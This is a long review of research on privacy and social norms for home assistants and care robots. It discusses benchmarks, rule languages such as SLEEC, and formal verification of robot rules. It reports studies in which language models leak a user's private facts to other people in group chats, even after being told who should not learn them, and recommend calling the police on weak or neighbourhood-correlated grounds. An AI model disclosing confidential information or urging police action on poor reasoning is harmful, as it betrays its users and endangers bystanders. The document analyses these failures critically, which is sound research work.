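A spoken reply reaches everyone in the room. Under contextual integrity, each listener is a separate recipient, so an assistant with $K$ private facts and $N$ listeners has to judge up to $N \times K$ pairs of fact and listener. Revealing even one fact to a listener who shouldn't hear it is a leak.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models leak a user's private information in group chats. The study generated 562 workplace chats, drawing on teams of 20 invented people. In each chat, the assistant speaks for one employee and has notes about that person. The notes mix sensitive facts, such as a chronic illness, with practical preferences, such as avoiding extra work. A colleague then asks the assistant a question, for example about scheduling. A good answer uses the preference and keeps the illness private. A second language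 model judged whether each answer leaked the sensitive information.

In one comparison, the assistant received the same material in a private conversation and in a group, and was told both times who should not learn the secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 9.9% of private conversations and 23.5% of group conversations, and GPT-5.5 in 14.2% and 26.7%. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.1 8B leaked slightly less often in groups. In the main test, without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked in 39.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 49.0%.

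Stricter instructions reduced leaks but also made answers less useful. The strictest privacy prompt cut GPT-5.5's leaks to 9.3%, but its share of useful answers fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. Another defence, PrivacyChecker, breaks the decision into explicit steps. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's leaks to 17.9%, while the share of useful answers barely changed, from 74.9% to 73.7%. That seems a good trade-off, though a leak in about one conversation in six is still a lot.

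Small models did worse. Qwen3 8B leaked in 69.2% of cases without a defence and 32.8% with PrivacyChecker. Families who worry about privacy may prefer a small model that runs inside the house, since it need not send their conversations to the manufacturer, but such a model could reveal more of what one family member tells it to the others.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also used simpler questions to find out why the leaks happened. The Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest models usually knew who was present, and many of their leaks occurred even though they had correctly answered every simpler question, including whether the group should learn the secret. Telling an assistant what is private may therefore not be enough to prevent leaks.

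*MuPPET*'s leak rates do not carry over to homes. The paper covers only workplaces and counts any disclosure of the private information as a leak, but a husband may already know about his wife's illness and need a reminder about her medicine. Family norms also tend to be less explicit than office norms, so it is harder to say which disclosures are wrong.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Residents may also expect an assistant to notice trouble without being asked, such as a tap left running or a door unlocked while everyone is out. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 4,400 samples, half of them normal. Some samples are snapshots of 62 devices, and others are sequences of device events. Some of the normal data comes from real smart homes, and GPT-5 generated the rest. The anomalies are all artificial. For example, the researchers might edit a normal record so that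 it shows the heater and the air conditioner on together.

Performance is again measured by an F1 score, which here combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. On snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3% and GPT-5 scored 79.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro raised an alarm on 29.7% of the normal snapshots and GPT-5 on only 5.5%. On sequences, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 67.6%, but raised an alarm on 78.2% of the normal ones. Half the samples are anomalous, so a program that always raised the alarm would score 66.7%, only 0.9 points below the best model.

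Even GPT-5's lower rate would be a nuisance in a real home, where anomalies are much rarer than one in two. If one snapshot in a thousand were anomalous, GPT-5's error rates would produce about 80 false alarms for every correct one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The sequences also came with a short description of the household, such as a single office worker or a family on holiday. A description of a real household soon goes out of date, and an assistant could then mistake a guest's ordinary behaviour for a fault or a break-in.

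False alarms have more serious consequences when they go to the police. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 real videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, which owners had posted publicly in 2019. Each showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators classed 365 as showing a theft or break-in and the other 563 as showing no crime. The researchers gave three models up to ten frames from each video and asked, separately, whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. They asked each question three times per video, so each model gave 2,784 responses to each question.

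| Model | "Yes" to a crime | "Yes" to calling the police | Refused the police question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 109 | 2,246 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0 | 1,284 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 337 | 1,237 | 0 |

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a cautious person might call before being sure, but some of the models' reasons were poor. In one video, a visitor was waiting for someone to answer the door. GPT-4 replied that there was no crime but recommended calling the police because the visitor might be looking through somebody else's mail.

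The models' recommendations were associated with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, although the prompts did not mention the location. The recommendations did not depend on the visitor's skin tone. Jain and colleagues fitted linear models to the recommendations, but what the video showed and where it was recorded explained only 10% to 37% of the variation, so most of what drove the answers remains unknown. In the Jiminy house, a family could at least read and dispute the ranking. The visitor in a doorbell video is a bystander and would probably never learn that a model had assessed the footage.

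All three models are now obsolete, so the numbers are only of historical interest. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still uses GPT-4's answer about the visitor to illustrate inconsistent norms. A later experiment is relevant to the use of cameras, though not to calling the police. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as queueing and not littering, and 30 comic strips of the same stories. The models judged the norms better from text than from pictures. It is unclear whether today's strongest models would answer the two police questions more consistently.

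### Rules in ordinary words

Developers can also give a model written rules. Google DeepMind does this for robots with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that guides the model's decisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, the second of which requires a robot to obey human orders unless that would harm a human. The law does not specify which resident to obey when two give opposite orders.

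The researchers generate constitutions automatically, tailor them to particular environments and use software to amend the wording. They check the results on ASIMOV, a set of questions that tests whether a model recognises unsafe actions in text and images. Some scenarios come from real injury reports, and the score is the share of safe-or-unsafe judgements that match those of human assessors (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more of the rare injuries and adds generated video and tasks about physical constraints (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025).

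Residents probably agree about most of these dangers, such as a robot leaving a knife where a toddler can reach it. They are more likely to disagree about cameras, visitors and the thermostat, and a high ASIMOV score is little evidence that a model would handle those disputes well.

Plain-language rules have an advantage over the argument graphs and lifting principles of the Jiminy house. A resident could write "do not enter my bedroom with the camera on" without a programmer, and everyone else could read it. A teenager could object to a rule before it took effect. But if anyone can edit the rules, a guest can delete the bedroom rule or add an exception "for safety" broad enough to cancel it.

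The model also has to interpret the words. It must determine whether a half-open door counts as entering, or whether a ban on cameras covers a microphone, and a replacement model may interpret the same text differently. If the text is amended automatically, a family could approve one version and later live under another. Models also score poorly on automations in *SMH-Bench*, and an automation is likewise a lasting rule stated in ordinary words. If models often get the trigger or the action wrong there, they will probably also misapply vaguer rules about dignity or privacy.

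Some safeguards would be simple. The assistant could record who changed a rule and when, and show every resident the new wording. It could also test the edited rules on a fixed set of household scenarios before adopting them, much as Dennis and Fisher recommend for the house that failed to evacuate at night. For robots, some protection doesn't depend on the rules. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes separate physical safety systems, for example to avoid collisions, and a badly worded household rule should not be able to switch those off.

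### Working from a resident's earlier decisions

Another approach avoids asking people to write rules. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, infer what a person would allow from what that person has already allowed or refused. Their system, ARIEL, describes each request to share data by the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then works in four steps:

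1. A language model ranks the possible values of each parameter except the subject. For example, it ranks data from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted, using the person's past decisions and, where those are silent, general social norms.
2. When a new request arrives, ARIEL finds earlier requests that differ from it in at most one parameter.
3. The language model places the two differing values in the ranking, and a fixed rule decides whether the old decision settles the new request.
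4. If several old decisions apply, the majority wins. If there is no majority, ARIEL asks the person.

Let $R'$ be the old request and $R$ the new one, and let $R \preceq R'$ mean that $R$ ranks no higher than $R'$ on any parameter, so that it is no more sensitive and goes to nobody less trusted. The fixed rule is

$$(R', \text{allowed}) \Rightarrow (R, \text{allowed}) \quad \text{if } R \preceq R',$$

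$$(R', \text{refused}) \Rightarrow (R, \text{refused}) \quad \text{if } R' \preceq R.$$

Suppose a resident let the assistant send her calendar to a neighbour, and her partner now requests it for the same purpose. ARIEL allows the request if the partner is above the neighbour in the trust ranking. The resident can later trace this decision to her earlier permission and the ranking, and correct whichever is wrong.

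Flemings and colleagues tested this on a survey in which 1,730 people had judged hypothetical scenarios about data from home voice assistants. They sampled 500 people and used 60 of each person's answers to predict 10 others, for 5,000 predictions in all. The test did not involve any real homes. When GPT-5 relied only on its general knowledge of privacy norms, its F1 score for recognising what a person would allow was just 27.1%. The table shows the results when it had the earlier answers.

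| Method with GPT-5 | F1, allowed | F1, refused | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers in the prompt, with the option to abstain | 80.0% | 91.1% | 4,921 |
| ARIEL | 87.4% | 94.2% | 3,810 |
| Earlier answers in the prompt, scored only on requests that ARIEL decided | 85.7% | 94.0% | 3,810 |

The last row suggests that ARIEL's advantage on this survey came mostly from recognising which questions to leave to the person. On the requests ARIEL did decide, ordinary prompting was almost as accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two were nearly equal on allowed requests, at 87.2% against 87.0%. ARIEL kept a clearer lead on a second survey, about student data. Knowing when to ask is also valuable, and ordinary prompting was poor at it. GPT-5 abstained on only 79 requests, while ARIEL referred 1,190 back to the person, almost a quarter. That is a lot of interruptions, and a new resident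 would get even more at first because ARIEL would have fewer past decisions to use.

Ten of the 20 mistakes the researchers examined came from a bad ranking. For example, housemates might appear only once in a person's history, which is too little to show how much that person trusts them. Another five mistakes came from people who contradicted themselves.

ARIEL also assumes that the data belongs to the one person whose decisions it has learned from, but much of what a home assistant records concerns more than one resident. If a camera films two partners arguing, and one has always allowed such clips to go to a relative while the other has always refused, ARIEL has no rule for deciding whose past decisions to follow.

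## A home care robot and the rules written for it

In the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), researchers programmed PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, to support a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches the ingredients for a simple pasta dish and reminds the person when to boil the water or add the pasta. It can call emergency support if the person is lying on the floor or a smoke alarm goes off. The researchers defined these tasks with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona.

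People agree on the SLEEC rules for ALMI, a home care robot, before it enters anyone's home, whereas a language-model assistant has to work out what residents want from what they say or have allowed before. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use ALMI to illustrate a five-stage process. Developers list the robot's capabilities, draw up rules with the other stakeholders, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that it complies.

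### From principles to rules

The list of capabilities contains events and measures. An event, such as `HumanOnFloor` or `CallEmergencySupport`, happens at an instant. A measure is a value the robot can read when needed, such as `humanAssents`, which records whether the person agrees to a call. A rule can refer only to items on this list. The list also shows where norms are needed. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors.

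For the second stage, Calinescu and colleagues point to *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022), which develops a method for a robot that helps people dress. The group that draws up the rules can include users, carers, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and community leaders. They choose relevant principles from moral philosophy, law, professional codes and local custom, and deliberately do not rank them. They then find a practical proxy for each principle. For example, assent is a proxy for autonomy, and voice recognition lets the robot obtain it.

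Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy is narrower than the principle it stands for. For example, a confused person who has just hit their head may refuse help aloud, and the robot would record a refusal even if they had not understood the question.

The group next writes a simple rule for each capability, looks for harm that the rule could cause, and adds "unless" clauses. The dressing robot's curtain rule grew in this way:

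| Clause | Effect | Principles it helps | Principles it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user asks | open the curtains | autonomy | privacy |
| unless the user is undressed | keep them closed and explain why | privacy, explainability | autonomy, psychological health |
| unless the user is highly distressed | open them | autonomy, psychological health | privacy |

This record of gains and losses is useful to anyone who later inspects the rule, but the rule is questionable. The privacy at stake is mostly the user's own, and a competent adult can usually waive it. Under this rule, the robot refuses a calm request to open the curtains but opens them if the user becomes highly distressed. It could instead ask her to confirm that she wants them open.

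*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents software that automates part of the drafting. It uses fixed templates to translate a model of the system's goals into SLEEC rules, which the stakeholders can then review. Whoever draws the goal model therefore strongly influences the first draft.

### The grammar

A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* and *guard*, then *response* within *time*". The trigger is an event, and the guard is an optional condition on the measures. The time limit is optional too. One or more clauses of the form "unless *guard*, then *response*" can follow, and the response in such a clause may be missing. ALMI's three sample rules are these:

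| Rule | when | then | unless | then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `MealTime` | `InformUser` within 10 minutes | `userOccupied` | `RemindLater` |
| R2 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 2 minutes | | |
| R3 | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes | `not humanAssents` | `not CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes |

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) define when a robot has kept such a rule. They describe its behaviour as a trace, a sequence of moments, each with its time, its events and the values of the measures. If the trigger occurs at time $t$, the robot fulfils "$e$ within $d$" if $e$ happens at some moment in the interval $[t,\ t+d]$, and "not $e$ within $d$" if $e$ happens at no moment in that interval.

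The conditions in a rule refer to the moment of the trigger, so if a person refuses help after a fall and changes their mind a minute later, R3 still bans a call for another three minutes. Once the ban ends, R3 neither requires nor forbids a call. R1 lets the robot postpone a meal reminder when the person is busy, but none of the three rules requires the robot to give it later, which could matter a great deal to someone who forgets to eat.

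### What "unless" means

In ordinary speech, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that Ana stays away when she is in Rome. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this is only a suggestion, because the speaker can add that Ana may join remotely from Rome without contradicting the first statement. They therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine and read "$\phi$ unless $\psi$" as a one-way conditional:

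$$\phi \text{ unless } \psi \;=\; \neg\psi \rightarrow \phi.$$

The phrase "in which case $\chi$" adds a second conditional, $\psi \rightarrow \chi$.

On this reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" removes the duty to open the curtains when the user is undressed but does not forbid opening them. Feng and colleagues use a very similar rule to show that a rule may not be enough to protect privacy. The rule's writers have to state the prohibition separately, as in the curtain rule.

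Let $a$ mean that the user asks for open curtains, $d$ that the user is dressed and $h$ that the user is highly distressed. Let $o$ be the duty to open the curtains, $n$ the duty not to, and $s$ the duty to explain the refusal. Troquard and colleagues translate the full rule as

$$(a \wedge d \rightarrow o)\ \wedge\ (a \wedge \neg d \wedge \neg h \rightarrow n \wedge s)\ \wedge\ (a \wedge \neg d \wedge h \rightarrow o).$$

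In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object that treating "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies. They replace it with a chain of conditions: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them. Once the user has asked, this chain gives the same decision about the curtains as the formula above in all four combinations of $d$ and $h$, and differs only in leaving out the explanation to the user.

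The dispute matters more when someone applies the general template to another rule. Assadi and Inverardi turn "when $c_0$ then $a_0$, unless $c_1$ in which case $a_1$" into "if $c_0$ then $a_0$, else if $c_1$ then $a_1$". If $c_0$ is the user's request, the robot opens the curtains at every request and never reaches the exception. The template works for their example because they used "the user is dressed" as $c_0$ and left the request out of the chain. An engineer who applied the template mechanically could lose an exception that the lawyers and ethicists had added.

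Rules with several "unless" clauses can also be ambiguous. Suppose a robot must bring a patient her medicine, unless she is asleep, in which case it waits, unless a nurse is present, in which case it gives the medicine to the nurse. The patient is awake and a nurse is present. In the translation by Troquard and colleagues, the second exception counts only if the first one applies, so the robot brings the medicine to the patient. Calinescu and colleagues have the robot follow the outermost exception whose condition is true, which is presumably the last one written, so the nurse gets the medicine. Troquard and colleagues mention this other grouping in a footnote. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule, since a dressed and highly distressed user gets open curtains either way.

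Even an agreed formula leaves choices to the programmer. Troquard and colleagues also run the curtain rule as a logic program, which treats the user as undressed unless it has a record that the user is dressed. If the sensor fails and no record arrives, a calm user's curtains stay closed. If the programmers had stored "undressed" instead of "dressed", the curtains would open after the same failure. A lawyer who read only the English rule could not tell which version the robot had. Assadi and Inverardi propose fuzzy thresholds for the vague terms "dressed" and "highly distressed".

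### A fall followed by a smoke alarm

R2 and R3 look compatible until a person falls, refuses a call and then a smoke alarm goes off. Let the fall happen at minute 0, let the ban on calls last $P$ minutes, and let the alarm sound at minute $s$. R3 forbids a call during $[0,\ P]$, and R2 requires one during $[s,\ s+2]$. The robot has no permitted moment to call if the ban covers the whole of the second interval:

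$$s + 2 \leq P, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0 \leq s \leq P - 2.$$

Calinescu and colleagues are inconsistent about $P$. Their table of rules lists a ban of 4 minutes, but their text describes shortening it from 3 minutes to 1. The rest of this section uses 4 minutes, with which the rules clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. With 3 minutes, the rules clash only if it sounds within one. Calinescu and colleagues write that the conflict arises when the alarm sounds within three minutes, which is too broad for either value. If $P$ is 4 and the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait a minute for the ban to end and still call before minute 5.

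If $P$ is below 2, no value of $s$ satisfies the inequality, so the proposed ban of 1 minute removes the clash when the fall comes first. The rules can still clash when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot hasn't yet called when, at minute 1.5, the person falls and refuses a call. The ban then lasts until minute 2.5, so the robot can't meet R2's deadline of minute 2. Calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but R2 allows the robot to wait.

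The shorter ban also weakens the protection for a person's refusal, cutting it from 4 minutes to 1 after every fall, including the great majority in which there is no fire. The robot checks R3's conditions at the moment of the fall, so adding a fire exception to R3, though it seems more natural, would miss an alarm that sounds afterwards.

Giving R2 priority over R3 would solve the problem in both orders. In discussing implementation, Calinescu and colleagues describe the smoke alarm as a higher-priority trigger that overrides the ban. But the written rules don't include this priority, so an inspector who read only the rules would not learn of it. If the engineers build the priority in anyway, the smoke alarm is no longer a reason to shorten the ban.

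### What the two checkers find

Calinescu and colleagues describe two tools for the third stage. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes in which a "tock" event marks each unit of time. A program named FDR then searches the possible behaviours. It compares rules in pairs and reports conflicts, such as the one between R2 and R3, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

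The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into an extended form of first-order logic and asks whether any behaviour satisfies a given set of constraints. Its users can also state purposes, which the robot must be able to achieve, and concerns, which the rules must prevent. Let $\mathcal{L}(R)$ be the set of traces that the rules $R$ allow. Feng and colleagues reduce four faults to the question of whether two sets of traces overlap:

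| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
| Rule $r$ conflicts with the others whenever it applies | $\mathcal{L}(R)$ contains no trace that triggers $r$ |
| Rule $r$ is redundant | $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus r)$ contains no trace that violates $r$ |
| The rules are too restrictive for purpose $p$ | $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(p) = \emptyset$ |
| The rules are insufficient to prevent concern $c$ | $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$ |

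They separately treat conflicts that arise only in certain situations. The conflict between R2 and R3 is one of these, because a robot can usually follow both.

One example shows why checking pairs of rules for conflicts isn't enough. A robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It can obey both rules, but together they make it leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so they are too restrictive if the robot is meant to stay with the person for half an hour.

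LEGOS-SLEEC also finds a serious fault in R3. An unconscious person cannot assent, so `not humanAssents` is true and R3 forbids the call. (Strictly, the robot may call once the ban has ended, but nothing requires it to.) Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, `userResponsive`, and apply the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. With the shorter ban, this gives the revised rule R3′:

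| Person on the floor | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| responsive, does not assent | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| unresponsive | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The repair requires the designers to return to the first stage, because the robot now needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reaction.

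Feng and colleagues tested their method on nine case studies, including care robots, drones that detect tree disease and manufacturing robots. Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds wrote 233 rules, and the analysis covered 62 issues, about one for every four rules. That rate is high for rules that experts wrote with care, which is a good reason to check rules automatically. A later paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), describes a better interface and clearer diagnoses, which four stakeholders from different disciplines tried.

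Both tools can find a fault only if people have given them the means to express it. The check on R3 works only if someone has written down that the robot must be able to help an unresponsive person. A group of ethicists and engineers without a carer or a user might not think to include this requirement.

### Explaining a conflict to the people who wrote the rules

Stakeholders also have to understand what a checker reports. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example with two rules about a fallen user. One requires a call within two minutes, and the other forbids a call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The raw report lists the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a row of "tocks", which mark the passing of time, and a lawyer would struggle to find the contradiction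 in it.

Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, gives a language model the rules, their formal translation, the report and a description of the robot. The model names the conflicting rules, describes a situation in which they clash and suggests two repairs with reasons. FDR still detects the conflicts, so users see them even if the model explains them wrongly, and they can run the check again after each edit.

Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair one rule set with the language model, then another 25 minutes to repair a different one without it.

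| Rule set | Method | Faults fixed | Time | Submissions to the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | by hand | 2 of 4 | ran out | 6 |
| ALMI | with language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | by hand | 2 of 4 | ran out | 8 |
| Forest drone | with language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

The result is encouraging because both groups worked by hand second, when practice should have helped them. But two groups are too few to show how large the benefit is. The researchers had also planted the faults, and participants reported some syntax errors in the suggestions.

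A suggested repair can also change what the rules protect. For R2 and R3, a model could propose a shorter ban, a longer deadline for fire calls or the removal of a rule. Each would pass the checker, but their effects on the person on the floor would be very different. Stakeholders who are short of time may well accept the first suggestion that removes the error.

### Building the rules in and verifying them

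In the fourth stage, the engineers connect each term in the rules to something the robot can detect or do. Calinescu and colleagues would label the training data to show which situations comply with the rules, and add guardrails that check the robot's decisions while it works. (A rehabilitation robot provides a fuller example of enforcement during operation.)

The translation can introduce new mistakes. They describe the guardrail for R3′ as blocking emergency calls unless the person assents or a smoke alarm is active, without mentioning `userResponsive`. This is probably just loose wording, but an engineer who followed it literally would bring back the ban on helping an unconscious person.

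The fifth stage checks a model of the robot's control software, drawn in RoboChart notation, against the rules. In the worked example, the engineers have mistakenly made the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool finds a trace in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. Three tocks, of one minute each, pass before the robot abandons the task, and two more pass before it obtains assent and calls. The call comes after five minutes, which breaks R3's four-minute limit.

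This kind of proof covers every behaviour of the model, including sequences that a tester might not try, but it doesn't show that `humanAssents` is accurate. If the speech recogniser transcribes the person's "now" as "no", the robot can follow R3′ and still leave them without help for at least a minute. Software can generate the robot's code from a verified model, which removes one source of error, but the sensors and learned components still need tests with people in real kitchens.

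### When a failure should stop the robot

Calinescu and colleagues state that failure at any stage rules out deployment, and they regard cancelling a robot that cannot pass as a positive outcome. This is convincing when verification fails, because the failure reveals a specific defect that the engineers can fix. It is also convincing when rules contradict each other. A robot cannot follow both R2 and R3 in the situation above, so if it went into homes with that conflict unresolved, the order of some lines of code might decide whether it called the fire brigade.

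The claim is much weaker when the stakeholders simply disagree. Calinescu and colleagues list disagreement over requirements among the possible grounds for cancellation. Yet Townsend and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs, write that a lack of consensus "should not be seen as a failure". They think people may have to live with some moral conflicts, in which case the task is to identify them and form a policy for how to proceed. If any unresolved disagreement stopped the project, every participant would have a veto, and whoever chose the participants would decide who had that power.

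Cancelling the robot can also harm people, since a person who lives alone and falls may lie on the floor for hours with no robot there to call anyone. Developers should compare the robot with the care that the person would otherwise receive, which may be a daily visit or nothing, and count the harm of withholding a useful robot. This doesn't excuse a known fault like the one in R3, particularly if relatives would visit less because they trusted the robot.

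A strict rule would also need a clear point at which elicitation is complete, and there isn't one. Both papers cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Townsend and colleagues would stop when further refinement no longer increases confidence, but deciding when that has happened requires judgement. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as an open problem.

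Neither paper names anyone to make the final decision. Townsend and colleagues leave the trade-offs to the stakeholders' considered judgement, and Calinescu and colleagues call for better methods of negotiation. The law settles some matters, since a robot used in the European Union must comply with the GDPR and the AI Act. The developer will probably decide the rest by default, because it employs the engineers and chooses whether to release the product.

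A better arrangement would give different people authority over different rules. The length of the ban after a refused call mainly affects the person who fell, so that person could set it in advance, with help from a doctor or relative if necessary. A fire also endangers the neighbours, so the user should not be able to switch off R2. Such changes are technically easy because revising the guardrails doesn't require retraining the whole robot, but Calinescu and colleagues don't specify who may make them. Whoever makes a change would have to run the checkers again, since raising the ban from one minute to three would bring back the clash with R2.

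## A rehabilitation robot whose rules are enforced while it works

ALMI's rules are checked in advance, but the robot also needs a runtime enforcer to make it follow them. Calinescu and colleagues describe such an enforcer only briefly. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) present one they built, called SLEEC@run.time. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, who must follow a strict diet and an exercise programme. The robot shows exercises on its tablet, counts repetitions with its camera, reminds patients about meals and calls staff. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends only to the robot.

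Nine SLEEC rules constrain the robot. Three are about the start of a training session, two about the session itself, and two about mealtimes. The other two apply at any time. Under S4, for example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot instead provides an approved snack and informs the nurse.

### From a sensor reading to an action

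The enforcer is separate from the software that plans the robot's ordinary work. It repeats a loop of four steps:

1. **Monitor.** It collects readings from the robot and converts them into conditions that are true or false. For example, a room at 26 °C or above counts as too warm.
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, it runs a model of the rules to find out which ones apply.
3. **Plan.** The model outputs the obligations that follow, with any delay or deadline.
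4. **Execute.** Another component translates each obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, which schedules everything the robot does.

The robot carries out its planned task unless a rule requires a different one, which then replaces it. The enforcer can also add an unplanned task, such as alerting a nurse. It never controls the motors itself, and the robot has to reach a stable state before it can safely switch tasks.

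None of the nine rules responds to what the robot is about to do, so the enforcer differs from a filter that examines each proposed action and deletes the forbidden ones. S3, for instance, prevents the robot from sharing training or medical data if the patient has not consented or the person asking lacks authorisation, but it applies only when a person asks. If the robot's own software sent the data to the manufacturer unprompted, none of the rules would stop it.

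The model of the rules is an abstract state machine, a formal description of a program as a series of states. At each step, the machine makes every change whose condition holds, all at once. Let $c_0$ be a rule's trigger, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the conditions of its two "unless" clauses, and $O_0$, $O_1$ and $O_2$ the matching obligations. The machine selects

$$
\begin{aligned}
O_0 &\quad \text{if } c_0 \wedge \neg c_1,\\
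O_1 &\quad \text{if } c_0 \wedge c_1 \wedge \neg c_2,\\
O_2 &\quad \text{if } c_0 \wedge c_1 \wedge c_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

It clears the previous obligations at every step and then evaluates all the rules in parallel, so two rules could impose incompatible obligations. The designers therefore list combinations that must never occur, such as opening and closing the door in the same step, and run simulations to look for violations before the robot uses the model.

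### Two patients under rule S2

S2 covers the pauses in a training session:

| Clause | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Default | the patient is not exercising | shows the next exercise after one minute |
| Unless | the patient did too few repetitions | encourages the patient |
| Unless | the robot has already encouraged the patient | asks on its tablet how the patient wants to go on |
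| Unless | the exercises have caused physical problems | says that the session is suspended and alerts the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the last "unless" clause whose condition is true takes priority. Suppose a man stops after seven of his ten leg raises. The robot encourages him, he manages one more and stops again, and the robot asks whether he would like to rest, stop or continue. If he replies that his knee hurts, every condition in the table is true, so the last clause applies and the robot suspends the session and calls the nurse.

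Now suppose a woman completes all ten repetitions, but her knee hurts afterwards. The published code ignores her pain and shows her the next exercise a minute later, although one would expect the robot to call the nurse, since the last true clause is again the one about physical problems. As the formula above shows, the code counts an exception only if every exception before it is also true. Here an earlier exception is false because she did all her repetitions.

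| Patient | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Knee hurts | Last true clause | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who stops at eight | yes | yes | yes | call the nurse | call the nurse |
| Woman who finishes | no | no | yes | call the nurse | show the next exercise |
| Patient who stops at seven because of pain | yes | no | yes | call the nurse | encourage |

The code follows the translation by Troquard and colleagues, which has the same effect on the medicine rule in the previous section. Here De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot encourages a patient first and can distinguish low motivation from a physical problem and avoid needless interruptions. They add that severe problems should be handled by the robot's ordinary software, not by the SLEEC rules.

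This defence is weak for the woman, whose motivation was never in doubt. The same code affects S5, the rule for what the robot does if a patient isn't ready at mealtime. Under its last exception, the robot alerts the nurse if there is a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but only if the patient is in REM sleep. If a patient at risk is awake, the robot just reminds them to eat. Separate rules for pain and low blood sugar would avoid both problems.

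### What the evaluation tested

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about the rules. All four were computing academics who had published on SLEEC, and they gave opinions rather than numerical scores. They found the rules generally correct and suggested changes, including a new rule, S2a, under which the robot encourages patients who complain of being tired unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

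The experts disagreed mainly about S3. One argued that refusing to share data without consent was a legal requirement and did not promote the patient's autonomy, while two others thought it did. De Sanctis and colleagues sided with the first. Another expert pointed out that S3 involves both the patient and the person asking for the data, and that a principle may apply to only one of them. The final table of rules specifies which person each principle applies to.

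They interviewed no patients, nurses or doctors, who might have noticed the case of the woman with the sore knee. The experts also seem to have missed a fault in S1, although three of the four had suggested changes to that rule. Under S1, if a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to leave the door open. But the rule ends "unless permission was not asked in which case do nothing". The "not" is probably a mistake, because taken literally it means that the robot does nothing until it has asked, so it never asks and the session never starts.

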